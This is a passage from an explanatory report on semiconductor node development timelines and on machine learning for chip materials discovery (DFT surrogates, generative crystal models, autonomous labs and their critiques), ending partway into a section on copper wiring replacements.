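# Using AI to speed the development of new chip processes and materials

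## How a new chip process is developed and timed

A semiconductor manufacturing process is the sequence of steps a factory uses to turn a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, into finished chips. Each generation of the process is called a node. Three companies make the most advanced processors: TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A full new node now arrives every two to three years and requires new transistor structures, wiring metals, insulators and manufacturing steps. Engineers have traditionally found these through physical theory, experience and many trials on real wafers. They now also use machine-learning models to estimate a material's properties before anyone makes it, choose the next tool setting to try, replace slow simulations or trace defects to their causes. How much time these models can save depends on how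 long each stage of development takes.

### The parts of a chip and how factories make them

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs between two terminals through a strip of silicon, the channel, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns that current on or off. A very thin insulating film between the gate and the channel blocks current but lets the gate's electric field through. As engineers shrink the transistor, the gate controls the channel less well, and some current leaks even when the switch is off.

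Chipmakers have redesigned the transistor several times to stop this leakage. In the 2000s they replaced the silicon dioxide film with a hafnium-based one and paired it with a metal gate. The new film has a higher dielectric constant (k), meaning it responds more strongly to an electric field. A high-k film can be thicker for the same electrical effect, so fewer electrons leak through. The FinFET came next, with its channel standing up as a fin so that the gate covers three sides. The newest design is the gate-all-around transistor. Jacobs, in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*, describes its channel as a stack of horizontal nanosheets, each surrounded by the gate. Intel's *Device Engineering*, a 2025 profile of the engineer who led the company's work on the new transistor, reports that the sheets can be about 10 nanometres apart, compared with about 30 for fins.

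Many layers of metal wiring, called the interconnect, sit above the transistors. An insulating film separates the wires. Engineers want this film to have a low dielectric constant (k), because the wires store charge across it, and that charge, together with the metal's resistance, delays every signal. Copper wires also need a thin barrier layer to keep copper atoms from moving into the insulator. TSMC's 2019 annual report lists research on low-k structures, barriers, single metals, and alloys of two and three elements.

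Factories build these structures by repeating a few basic operations. In lithography, a scanner projects a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and a developer then washes part of the coating away to leave a stencil. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In etching, a reactive gas or liquid removes material wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Deposition adds a film.

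Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is the most precise way to add a layer. The tool lets in a first gas, whose molecules attach to the surface until no free sites remain. It flushes out the excess and lets in a second gas, which reacts with the attached molecules to form a thin layer of the desired material. The tool then flushes again and repeats the cycle. Because each reaction stops by itself, the number of cycles sets the thickness. At 0.1 nanometres per cycle, a 2-nanometre film takes 20 cycles. The film also grows evenly where a straight beam can't reach, such as the underside of a nanosheet.

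To make a nanosheet transistor, the factory grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium across the wafer, etches the stack into narrow strips, dissolves the silicon-germanium from between the silicon sheets, and coats the exposed sheets with insulator and gate metal. Each of these operations is a process step, and the tool settings for a step (gas flows, power, pressure, temperature, time) are its recipe. A full process has hundreds of steps, and a good recipe for one can ruin another. For example, the high heat needed to form a film may damage metal already on the wafer. Making all the steps work together is called integration.

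Engineers improve a process in learning cycles. In each cycle, they choose an experiment, run it on wafers, measure the wafers and decide what to change. A cycle on a single film may take days, while one that sends wafers through the entire process takes weeks or months.

### One node from pathfinding to volume production

The public record of how TSMC developed its 2-nanometre node, N2, is fairly complete. Open-ended research comes before any node programme, and much of it happens outside the company. TSMC works with the research centre imec in Belgium and the Semiconductor Research Corporation in the United States. It says its own researchers study materials and devices that it might adopt ten or more years from now.

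Pathfinding is the stage when a chipmaker compares the available structures, materials and process steps and picks a set for one node. SemiMedia's *TSMC announces the launch of 2nm process development* (September 2019) reported that TSMC had set up a 2nm pathfinding group and expected development to take four years, with production by 2024. The Taipei Times (2020), citing TSMC's annual report, also put the start of 2nm research and development in 2019. At the end of pathfinding, the group gives the development organisation a process definition and targets for speed, power and density.

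In development, engineers turn that definition into working wafers. According to TSMC's 2020 annual report, N2 moved that year from research and pathfinding into development, where engineers designed test structures and test vehicles (chips made only to try out the process), made masks and ran pilot wafers. TSMC reported that by 2022 engineers were setting up the manufacturing baseline, a complete process flow against which they can measure every later change. They were also raising yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), improving the resistance and capacitance of transistors and wires, and evaluating reliability. By then, major customers had finished designing their reusable circuit blocks and begun checking them in silicon.

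Those customers must start designing before the process is finished, because designing a chip takes years too. The chipmaker therefore gives them a process design kit (PDK), which imec describes as a software environment where designers simulate and check circuits using realistic models of the technology. The kit contains transistor models, a description of the wiring layers and the design rules for shapes the factory can make. imec also builds pathfinding kits for technologies that do not exist yet, so university groups can test ideas against a predicted process.

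The early versions of a commercial kit are also partly predictions. Chung-Hsun Lin, the subject of the Intel profile, calls the PDK an "implied contract" with customers. At first it records what the development teams think they can achieve. Later the teams change the kit as little as possible and adjust the silicon to match it. For Intel's coming 14A node, AnySilicon (2026) reported in May that customers already had version 0.5 and that version 0.9 was due in October, with risk production expected in 2028. A better material found after customers have designed around the kit may therefore have to wait for the next node, even if a model found it quickly.

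The next stage is risk production, in which the factory makes chips from customers' designs before the process has passed all its tests. Customers accept that some of this work may be wasted. According to TSMC's 2024 report, N2 was near this point. Customers had qualified their circuit blocks, the first customer had handed over a finished design for manufacture (a tape-out), and the mask group had completed its technology transfer. Full qualification means passing the reliability and yield tests that come before volume production. TSMC was still working on this qualification in 2025 while more designs came in, and it began volume production of N2 in the fourth quarter.

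The central research organisation does most of the work on a new node, and engineers at the individual factories improve the process once they have it. Progress is rarely even across all targets. Lin says that yield, performance and reliability "always hurt each other", so improving one may set back the other two.

A14, the node after N2, shows what outsiders can see of a process late in development. In July 2026, with risk production due in 2027, chief executive C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that an internal test vehicle had reached close to 90% of device performance and close to 90% yield on a 256-megabit memory array. The array's many tiny, identical cells make it sensitive to defects, but its yield is not the same as the yield of a large customer chip.

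Claims of "volume production" also need careful reading. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* dates the start of 2nm-class production to mid-2025 at Samsung, November at Intel and December at TSMC. But Intel's wafers came from development lines in Oregon, and Samsung's process was arguably a renamed version of an earlier one.

### Full nodes, derivatives and names

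A full node greatly improves speed, power and density, but customers must redesign their chips to use it. A derivative improves an existing node, often keeping the same design rules so that customers can carry old designs over cheaply. TSMC's schedule includes both. The table combines figures from TSMC, Jacobs and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Process | Volume production | Type | Gain stated by TSMC |
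|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | full node, first nanosheets | over N3E: 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power; about 15% denser |
| A16 | 2027 | N2 family with power wiring on the back of the wafer | over N2P: 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power; 7–10% denser |
| N2U | 2028 | derivative of N2 | over N2P: 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power; 2–3% denser logic |
| A14 | 2028 | full node, second-generation nanosheets | over N2: 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power; about 20% denser |
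| A13 | 2029 | shrink of A14 | over A14: 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power wiring on the back | no figures published |

N3E is a derivative of N3, and N2P is a derivative of N2. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that Wei repeated the A14 dates in October 2026.

TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14. The factory prints the same layout at 97% of its former width and height, which reduces the area by about 6% (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). A12 is harder to classify because it belongs to the A14 family, but makers of data-centre chips will compare it with A16, and Tom's Hardware expects the step from A16 to A12 to be about as large as a full node.

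Counting names is therefore a poor way to measure progress. With N2P and a high-speed variant, N2X, the list has eight names between 2025 and 2029, or about one every six months, but only two are full nodes. The numbers in the names are also misleading, because they aren't real dimensions. TSMC puts the gain in density from "2 nanometres" to "14 ångströms" (1.4 nanometres) at about 20%. If the names were real measurements, everything on the chip would shrink to 0.7 of its former width, which would halve the area and double the density.

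Gain per year is a better measure. If a node improves some quantity by a factor G over t years, the yearly rate is G^(1/t) − 1. Assuming 2.5 years between N2 and A14 (TSMC has not said when in 2028 production starts), a 20% gain in density is about 7.6% a year, a 10–15% gain in speed is 4–6% a year, and a 25–30% cut in power is 11–13% a year. A13, a modest derivative of A14, gives about 6.4% more density in one year, which nearly matches the full node's yearly rate. It lags on power, where Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* puts its improvement in energy efficiency over A14 at 5%.

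The yearly figure still depends on the starting point. Hardwareluxx reported in November 2026 that TSMC now compares A14 with N2P, which arrived later than N2, and that one slide gives a 25% gain in density, or nearly 12% a year over roughly two years. The figure can differ from earlier ones even if A14 has not changed, because the baseline is different and the definition of density may be too. Tom's Hardware notes that TSMC's published "chip density" assumes a mixture of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits, while other figures cover logic alone. Anyone who says that AI has sped up progress between nodes should state both processes, both production dates and the kind of circuit.

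### Lead time and node interval

Two measures describe the pace of process development. The node interval is the time between the start of volume production of one full node and the start of volume production of the next. The lead time is how long one technology takes from its beginning to volume production.

TSMC's N7 process went into volume production in 2018, according to SemiWiki. N5 followed in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and TSMC has scheduled A14 for 2028. The intervals average about 2.5 years, though the step from N3 to N2 took about three.

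Lead time is much longer. Wei said in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." In April, as SemiWiki quotes him, he said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two after that. Some of the construction can happen while engineers are still developing the process, so the total is not simply the sum of development time and factory time. Wei's range is somewhat longer than lead time in the strict sense, because it includes the ramp, which continues after volume production begins.

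N2 provides a check on that range. It took about six years from the start of research and development in 2019 to volume production in late 2025, or four to five years from the start of the development stage. The start of that stage is uncertain because TSMC's 2020 annual report dates it to 2020, while TSMC's overview for 2021 dates it to 2021 and lists the same tasks. Production was originally planned for 2024, so N2 was about a year late. A lead time without a stated starting point can easily be off by two years, which is more than many of the savings people hope to get from AI.

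A lead time of six years and an interval of 2.5 fit together because generations overlap. In a steady state:

interval = lead time ÷ number of generations in progress

This is a form of Little's law from queueing theory, which says that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one spends inside. With 2.5 years between generations, a lead time of five years means 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 generations are under way at once, and a lead time of seven years means 2.8. TSMC's reports are consistent with this. In 2020 the company handed 5nm over to manufacturing, had 3nm and 2nm in full development, and was already looking beyond 2nm. In 2025 it was raising the yield of N2, setting up the baseline for A14 and exploring later nodes.

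The equation also shows why a shorter lead time need not bring new nodes more often. Suppose that AI cuts lead time from six years to four. If the company still starts a new node every 2.5 years, customers still get one every 2.5 years, but the number of generations in progress falls from 2.4 to 1.6. The company benefits because it needs fewer teams working in parallel and can choose its materials two years later, with better information.

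When each stage has one team and one set of equipment, the slowest stage sets the interval between new nodes. Suppose pathfinding lasts 1.5 years, development 2.5, and qualification and ramp 2. A new node can enter development only when the previous one leaves it, so the interval is 2.5 years. Cutting pathfinding to six months lowers the lead time from six years to five but doesn't change the interval. Cutting development to 1.5 years shortens the interval only to two years, because qualification and ramp are then the slowest stage. The company could also shorten the interval by hiring a second development team, even if every stage took as long as before.

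Real programmes are less tidy than the example, since stages overlap and companies move engineers between them. The example still shows why it matters whether a claimed saving came in the stage that holds up the next node. The equipment maker Applied Materials aims to halve lead times, but even that would not by itself halve the interval between nodes.

Customers also affect the interval. TSMC now lists its A16 process for 2027, a year later than before. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president there, told Tom's Hardware that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the start of volume production depended on customers' products. If that is right, faster development would not have brought A16 to market earlier.

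### How long past transistor changes took

New transistor structures have much longer histories than the nodes that introduced them. The length of that history again depends on where one starts counting, so the table gives both an early demonstration of the idea and a later one close to the form that went into production.

| Change | Early demonstration | Closer to the production form | First volume production | Lead time |
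|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | late 1990s, hafnium and zirconium oxide films | 2003, Intel | 2007, Intel 45nm | 8–10 years; 4 years |
| FinFET | 1989, Hitachi | 1998, University of California, Berkeley | 2011, Intel 22nm | 22 years; 13 years |
| Gate-all-around | 1988, Toshiba, vertical channel | 2017, stacked nanosheets by IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries | 2022, Samsung 3nm | 34 years; 5 years |

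TSMC took at least 18 years to bring nanosheet transistors from first work to volume production. Wei said in 2022 that the company had been working on them for more than 15 years (TSMC, 2022), and N2 arrived in late 2025. Intel's gate-all-around transistor, based on the same idea, took about seven years, counted from 2018, when Lin joined to lead the pathfinding group for devices. The two figures do not show that Intel was faster, because Intel's count starts at pathfinding and TSMC's at early research.

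Much of the time in the table's longer cases was spent waiting. Nobody needed a gate on every side of the channel in 1988, because flat transistors were still shrinking well and chipmakers had little reason to adopt a structure that was harder to build. Faster calculations would not have removed that wait. New wiring metals such as ruthenium have also had long waits. The part that AI could plausibly shorten is the roughly four to seven years from a convincing device, or the start of pathfinding, to volume production. During those years, engineers know roughly what they want to build but are still learning how to make it work on every wafer.

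## Calculating and proposing candidate materials

Pathfinding often begins when an existing material no longer meets a need. For example, an insulator may leak too much current once it is thin enough. Thousands of compounds might do better, but growing and measuring a film of one takes days or weeks. Chipmakers and their suppliers therefore use calculations to rule out as many as they can before making samples.

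### From a requirement to a short list

Semiconductor Engineering's *Machine Learning Tools Accelerate Materials Discovery* describes the search as a funnel. Each stage removes some candidates with a test that takes more resources and provides more information than the one before. A team might begin with a database search, then get quick estimates from a trained model, run full quantum-mechanical calculations, and finally grow films of the few compounds that remain.

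The team must first specify the properties it needs. Geoffrey Pourtois, a principal researcher at imec, gives the example of a "better" insulator to go between wires. Better could mean a lower dielectric constant, more mechanical strength or less reaction with a new wiring metal. A search on dielectric properties alone may return thousands of compounds, of which only a few meet the other conditions. If one compound in twenty passes each of three independent tests, 10,000 candidates shrink to 500, then 25, then about one. A team that leaves out the third requirement will take 25 materials to the laboratory, and about 24 of them will fail it.

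*What's Missing?*, a set of slides by Gottscho from the equipment maker Lam Research, starts the loop with the requirements of the system and the device. A material is then tested twice, first after synthesis and measurement and again after engineers have integrated it into a device. Calculation mostly helps a team choose which materials to put through the first test.

### Density functional theory

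Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard method for calculating a material's properties from its atomic structure. Those properties depend on how electrons are arranged around the atomic nuclei, which Schrödinger's equation describes. Nobody can solve that equation exactly for a real material, because the solution for N electrons is a function of all 3N of their coordinates. DFT instead uses the density of electrons at each point, which is a function of only three coordinates, but physicists then have to approximate the part of the energy that comes from the subtler ways electrons stay apart.

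A DFT program starts from a guessed electron density, calculates the electric field it produces, solves for the electrons in that field and obtains a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. The final density gives the energy of the structure and the force on every atom. The program can then shift the atoms until the forces vanish, a step called relaxation.

To judge whether a compound is stable, they compare its energy with that of its competitors:

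energy above the hull = energy of the candidate − energy of the best mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition

The "hull" is the line or surface that joins the lowest energies across all compositions. If a candidate has an energy of −1.95 electronvolts (eV) per atom and the best mixture has −2.00, the candidate lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by breaking down into that mixture. Searches often keep candidates up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, because some of these materials last indefinitely once formed, such as diamond, which is slightly less stable than graphite.

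These energies describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero, and a different structure can be more stable at higher temperatures. The Materials Project, a public database of DFT results, lists 21 forms of silicon dioxide within 0.01 eV of the hull. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) notes that cristobalite, the second most common form in reality, is not among them.

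Heat also encourages disorder, in which two elements share the same set of positions at random. For equal amounts of the two, ideal mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1000 °C this is 0.076 eV, which is larger than the energy difference that makes many predicted compounds more stable than the alternatives. A standard DFT calculation repeats one small ordered cell, so it omits this term.

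Defects and interfaces are also difficult because they need large models. If one atom in 10,000 is missing from an insulator, a faithful model needs 10,000 atoms. The boundary between an insulator and silicon also needs a large model, because the two materials rarely line up within a small cell. The computing time for conventional DFT rises roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take about 1,000 times as long.

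DFT gets some properties wrong even for perfect crystals. One is the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. A wide gap helps an insulator block leakage. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (Gu, Le and colleagues, 2026) notes that DFT underestimates the gap of many wide-gap oxides by 1–2 eV.

Faster computers shorten the calculations but leave these errors in place. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* describes the company's work with Applied Materials in 2026. DFT simulations that had taken five days on 64 CPU cores took about two hours on one B200, an NVIDIA data-centre processor, a speedup of about 55 times. The gain came from a different processor and a software library written for it, not from replacing the physics calculations with a learned model. The speedup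 figure does not account for differences in price and power use between one B200 and 64 CPU cores.

The figure also doesn't measure how long it takes to get a usable material. If evaluating a candidate takes six months and this calculation takes five days of that, the speedup shortens the evaluation by less than 3%. The larger benefit is that the team can consider more candidates. In the five days the CPU cores took to finish one calculation of this size, one B200 can finish about 55.

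### Machine-learned potentials and other surrogates

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation to a slow simulation or experiment. The most important surrogate for DFT is the machine-learned potential, which predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them.

Researchers train a potential on many atomic arrangements whose energies and forces have already been calculated with DFT. For each atom, a neural network takes in the types and positions of the neighbours within a few tenths of a nanometre and outputs that atom's share of the energy. The shares add up to the total energy, and the slope of the total as an atom moves gives the force on that atom. Training adjusts the network until the energies and forces match DFT. Since most potentials consider only nearby atoms, computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to its cube. Researchers can therefore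 simulate thousands of atoms in a glassy film or follow a hot surface as its atoms move.

CHGNet, the potential that Gu and colleagues used, was trained on DFT calculations for more than 1.5 million structures. They tested it on 32 structures made of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen, and its average error against DFT was 0.022 eV per atom. The form of hafnium oxide that is useful in some memory chips typically lies only about 0.05 eV above the most stable form, so the error is nearly half that difference, although errors for similar structures may partly cancel. The 32 structures also came from the Materials Project, whose calculations were used to train CHGNet, so the test is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar arrangements.

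Potentials are most likely to fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. As Semiconductor Engineering explains, a potential interpolates between reference calculations, for example between a perfect crystal and the immediate surroundings of a defect. Outside the range of those calculations it still returns an energy, with no indication that the value is an extrapolation. A potential trained on the interiors of crystals may be inaccurate for a surface, where atoms lack half their neighbours, or for a reacting molecule. Sometimes the error is obvious because the simulated atoms fly apart. More often the structure looks reasonable and only a new DFT calculation reveals the error.

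Researchers often check a machine-learned potential by training several versions from different random starting points. The versions' predictions tend to diverge more for atomic arrangements that are less like the training data. Researchers run DFT on the arrangements where the predictions differ most, add the results to the training set and train again. The check can miss an error that all the versions share.

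Other surrogates predict a property directly, without first predicting energies. Gu and colleagues used one, ALIGNN, to estimate band gaps. Its average error against DFT was 0.365 eV, accurate enough to rank groups of candidates but not to choose reliably between two similar ones. Because ALIGNN was trained on DFT band gaps, it also reproduces DFT's tendency to underestimate them.

### Models that propose new compounds

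Generative models can propose new structures, whereas a database search finds only those already entered. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to crystals in small steps, and a neural network learns to undo each step. To generate a crystal, the model starts from a random arrangement of atoms and removes noise until a plausible structure remains. The user can ask for particular elements or for a structure near the hull.

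Many of the proposed structures are useless, so researchers filter them. They discard structures with impossible charges, relax the rest with a machine-learned potential, calculate the energy above the hull and remove duplicates. They then predict the property they want and run DFT on the best candidates. Some teams add a score for whether a chemist could make the compound. These scores tend to be too optimistic, partly because chemists seldom publish failed attempts, so the models have few to learn from.

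A generated structure that passes screening may still not be very new. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, sampled 10,000 crystals from each of five generative models and kept those that were chemically valid and within 0.1 eV of the hull. They then checked whether each remaining crystal matched one in the training data or could be reproduced by swapping elements in a training crystal and relaxing the result. Depending on the model, 81% to 92% fell into one of these two groups. For MatterGen, 20.5% were copies, 60.6% were swaps and 18.9% were neither. All of its cubic crystals were copies or swaps.

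Swapping elements in known compounds is a legitimate way to find new ones. When Negishi and Walsh applied the same test to crystals held back from the training data, 88% were swaps, which reflects how chemists have long worked. But chemists can swap elements without a generative model. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compared four generative techniques with two older methods and found that one of the older methods, exchanging ions in known compounds, was better at producing novel materials. A company that credits generative AI with a discovery should therefore show that simple substitution would have missed it.

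### Insulators, precursors and photoresists

Gu and colleagues provide the clearest public example of the whole funnel for a chip material. They studied mixed oxides of zirconium and hafnium, the metal in today's high-k gate insulators. MatterGen generated 10,000 structures. After relaxation with CHGNet, 2,212 lay within 0.1 eV of the hull, and 991 of those had about two oxygen atoms for each metal atom, as a stable insulator of this family should. ALIGNN then predicted that more hafnium would widen the band gap and more zirconium would raise the dielectric constant. The group judged that the best compromise was for hafnium to make up about 30–50% of the metal atoms.

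They then grew films about 4.5 nanometres thick by a variant of ALD, with hafnium shares of 64%, 50% and 25%. The measured dielectric constants were 18.5, 29.1 and 31.2, rising with zirconium content as predicted. A film with a constant of 31.2 can be about 1.7 times as thick as one with a constant of 18.5 and store the same charge.

The experiment shows that models trained on bulk crystals can rank real thin films, but engineers already knew this family of oxides well. Of the 991 candidates, 697 contained equal amounts of hafnium and zirconium, because the training data cluster there, and researchers already favoured that mixture. ALIGNN also predicted only the electrons' contribution to the dielectric constant. Atomic movement contributes much of the rest in these oxides, but the database behind the model has full calculations for only about 5,000 structures, compared with more than 34,000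 for electrons alone.

Engineers can also add small amounts of another element to hafnium oxide. *Deep-Learning-Accelerated Dopant Selection for High-k HfO2 Dielectrics* (Masroor, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared yttrium, silicon and aluminium. It modelled the disordered mixtures using special quasi-random structures, repeating cells with atoms placed so that their local surroundings resemble those in a random mixture. It found that stability, band gap and dielectric constant do not improve together, so the right additive depends on the application. As Pourtois also points out, someone must decide which property matters most before a model can pick the best insulator.

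The models have few examples of insulators with extremely high dielectric constants to learn from. Before the search described in *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning* (2026), the Materials Project contained only 14 compounds with values above about 150. The search used a large language model to guide the choice of candidates.

A new insulator also needs a gas that can deposit it. The first gas in an ALD cycle, called the precursor, has to carry the wanted element and stick to the surface by reacting with it. DFT can simulate this reaction, but an expert has to choose which molecules and surfaces to calculate. *Experimentally Grounded Machine Learning of Precursor-Surface-Reactant Chemistry in Atomic Layer Deposition* (Gu, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a surrogate on experiments, using 560 published results that cover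 76 precursors, 27 surfaces and 20 second gases. The surrogate predicts whether the precursor will stick and whether a film will grow.

The model scored 79% on the first question and 85% on the second. These scores are balanced accuracies, which average its success rates on the "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing would score 50%. On experiments from the group's own laboratory, it was right in 83% of cases with new surfaces and in 71% of sticking predictions for new pairs of precursor and surface.

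When the model predicted that a precursor would stick, it was right 92% of the time. But when it predicted that a precursor would not stick, it was wrong in 65 of 155 cases. The model is therefore safer for deciding which precursors to try first than for deciding which to discard, because a laboratory that used it to discard precursors would throw away good ones.

The same work measured how a surrogate's accuracy falls on unfamiliar chemistry. The group removed each precursor from the training data in turn and tested the model on it. For precursors with both outcomes on record, balanced accuracy in predicting sticking averaged 66%, and for some chemically unusual molecules it was no better than chance. The model also made little use of temperature, which often decides whether an ALD reaction works. In one case it predicted an 87% chance of growth at 100 °C where the experiment had recorded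 none. It represented each surface by the bulk crystal, without the defects and attached hydroxyl groups present on a wafer.

Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, are harder to screen because no single calculated number predicts how well one will print. An EUV photon carries 92 eV, about 14 times as much as a photon from the previous generation of scanners, so the same dose contains about one fourteenth as many photons. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that photons arrive at random, and that if N arrive on average, the relative fluctuation is 1/√N. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 510 photons fall on a square 5 nanometres wide. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, about 100, the fluctuation is 10%, which is enough to roughen the edge of a line.

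Absorbing more photons reduces this noise, and *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) calls absorption at 92 eV the primary measure for screening resist materials. Chemists can raise absorption by adding heavy atoms such as iodine, but the same paper reports that DFT-based simulations do not accurately model what happens in such molecules. Strong absorption can also be a disadvantage. *More is not always better* (2026) examined a fluorine-rich photoacid generator, the ingredient meant to release acid on exposure and so change the resist's solubility. This molecule absorbs EUV light well, but the absorbed photon can knock out an electron and break the molecule apart in a way that limits the resist's performance. A model trained to maximise absorption would have ranked the molecule highly. Wu and colleagues argue that chemists must tune the resist and its process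 conditions together, which a search over molecules alone cannot do.

### Whether predicted compounds get made

In 2023 Google DeepMind released GNoME, a set of 2.2 million predicted crystals, of which about 380,000 should be stable, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). The chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) objected to calling them materials and thought the announcement should have described them as predictions of crystalline inorganic compounds.

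*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. It mixed and heated powders, measured the products with X-rays and used machine learning to plan the next attempt. A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days, and its researchers reported making 41 of them, all supposedly new (Chemistry World, 2024).

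Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data. Their critique, Leeman (2024), concluded that none of the products was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered compounds, and the predictions had described ordered versions of them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, found four results inconclusive and removed one compound that had been in the training data, which left 36 confirmed successes out of 57. A-Lab showed that robots can quickly make most of the powders on a list, but not that any of those powders were new to science.

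MatterGen had the same problem. As a demonstration, its developers made one of the materials it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) showed that the product matched a disordered compound reported in 1971 and already in MatterGen's reference data. The software had failed to match the two because the predicted structure was ordered. *MatterGen* (2023) itself warns that the model may generate several ordered versions of a single disordered material.

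Later teams have tried to choose more carefully. Prein and colleagues began with 4.4 million predicted structures and scored how likely a laboratory was to succeed in making each one. In their test data, only 53% of the compounds within 0.05 eV of the hull had a recorded synthesis, so that threshold alone would have been a weak filter. Selecting by their score raised the share to 76%. Further filters left about 500 candidates, and the group tried to make 24 of them in three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be measured. Seven of the other 16 contained the target compound, but chemists had already reported six of those compounds, and the seventh made up only 3.3% of its sample.

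*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest recent test. The group took 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so, melted the elements together in an electric arc and measured the results. Only six samples formed a predicted ordered structure, and three of those were clearly new compounds. Two more formed structures other than the predicted ones, one new and one already known. Eleven formed disordered mixtures, and another eleven separated into other phases. In the last four, the group could not identify everything that had formed, but the predicted structure was absent.

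| Test | Attempted | Target formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36, counting disordered versions | none, according to Leeman |
| Prein and colleagues | 24, of which 16 measurable | 7 | 1, as a trace |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6, ordered versions only | 3 |

One of the failures, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, illustrates the effect of disorder. Molybdenum and iridium make up half the atoms, so mixing them randomly lowers the free energy by half of 0.076 eV, or 0.038 eV per atom, at the 1000 °C used to anneal the sample. The predicted order would be stable only if it lowered the energy by more than that. The X-ray pattern showed no such order. A separate model that predicts disorder from the chemical formula had given this compound a 90% chance of being disordered, compared with 20% or less for the three new compounds. Screening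 with that model first would have avoided some work, but several compounds with a predicted disorder risk near zero also failed to form.

Success rates vary so much between chemical families that an average is of little use. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. This gives chipmakers a reason to favour predictions close to materials their engineers already know, as in the hafnium and zirconium example.

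These tests used bulk samples, whereas a chip needs a film a few nanometres thick. Strain and surfaces can stabilise a structure in a film that would not survive in bulk, but growing the film also requires a suitable precursor and a temperature that the rest of the wafer can withstand. The success rate for powders is therefore only a rough guide to the rate for films, and a report of a new chip material should include whether anyone has grown it as a film.

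Companies are now investing in the same combination of prediction and automated synthesis. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Periodic Labs, whose founders include co-creators of GNoME and MatterGen, raised $300 million in 2025 and plans to build autonomous laboratories for making powders. Its work for the chip industry addresses a later stage of development. According to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, the company is building AI agents for a semiconductor manufacturer that has trouble removing heat from its chips. The agents help engineers interpret experimental data and decide what to try next, which could shorten the cycle of testing and learning even without a new compound. The US government is also taking a minority stake in SandboxAQ in connection with an award for AI-based discovery of chip materials. The announcement from NIST, the US standards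 institute, describes faster development as a goal of the award, not something SandboxAQ has already achieved.

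## Searching for a replacement for copper wiring

Copper replaced aluminium as the main wiring metal of advanced chips in the late 1990s. It conducts very well in bulk, but its resistivity rises sharply in the narrowest lines, so chipmakers want a material whose resistivity rises less at those widths. The search uses the same kind of funnel as the search for insulators. Several groups have published their screens in detail, and others have measured some of the leading candidates as nanometre-scale wires, so predictions can be compared with experiments.

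### Why copper gets worse in narrow lines

A wire's resistance equals its resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-sectional area. In thick wires, resistivity depends only on the material, so halving the width and height quadruples the resistance. In very thin copper wires, the resistance rises faster than that because the resistivity also increases.

Copper's resistivity rises in very narrow lines because electrons scatter more often. In bulk copper at room temperature, an electron travels about 39 nanometres on average, a distance called the mean free path, before a vibrating atom or a defect deflects it. In a line 10 nanometres wide, it usually reaches a side wall first, and a rough wall sends it off in a random direction. The boundaries between the copper's many small crystals, called grains, also reflect electrons. Maeng and Lee (2026), in *Cobalt Binary Compounds for Advanced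 Interconnect Materials*, put the resistivity of copper in a 10-nanometre line at about ten times its bulk value.

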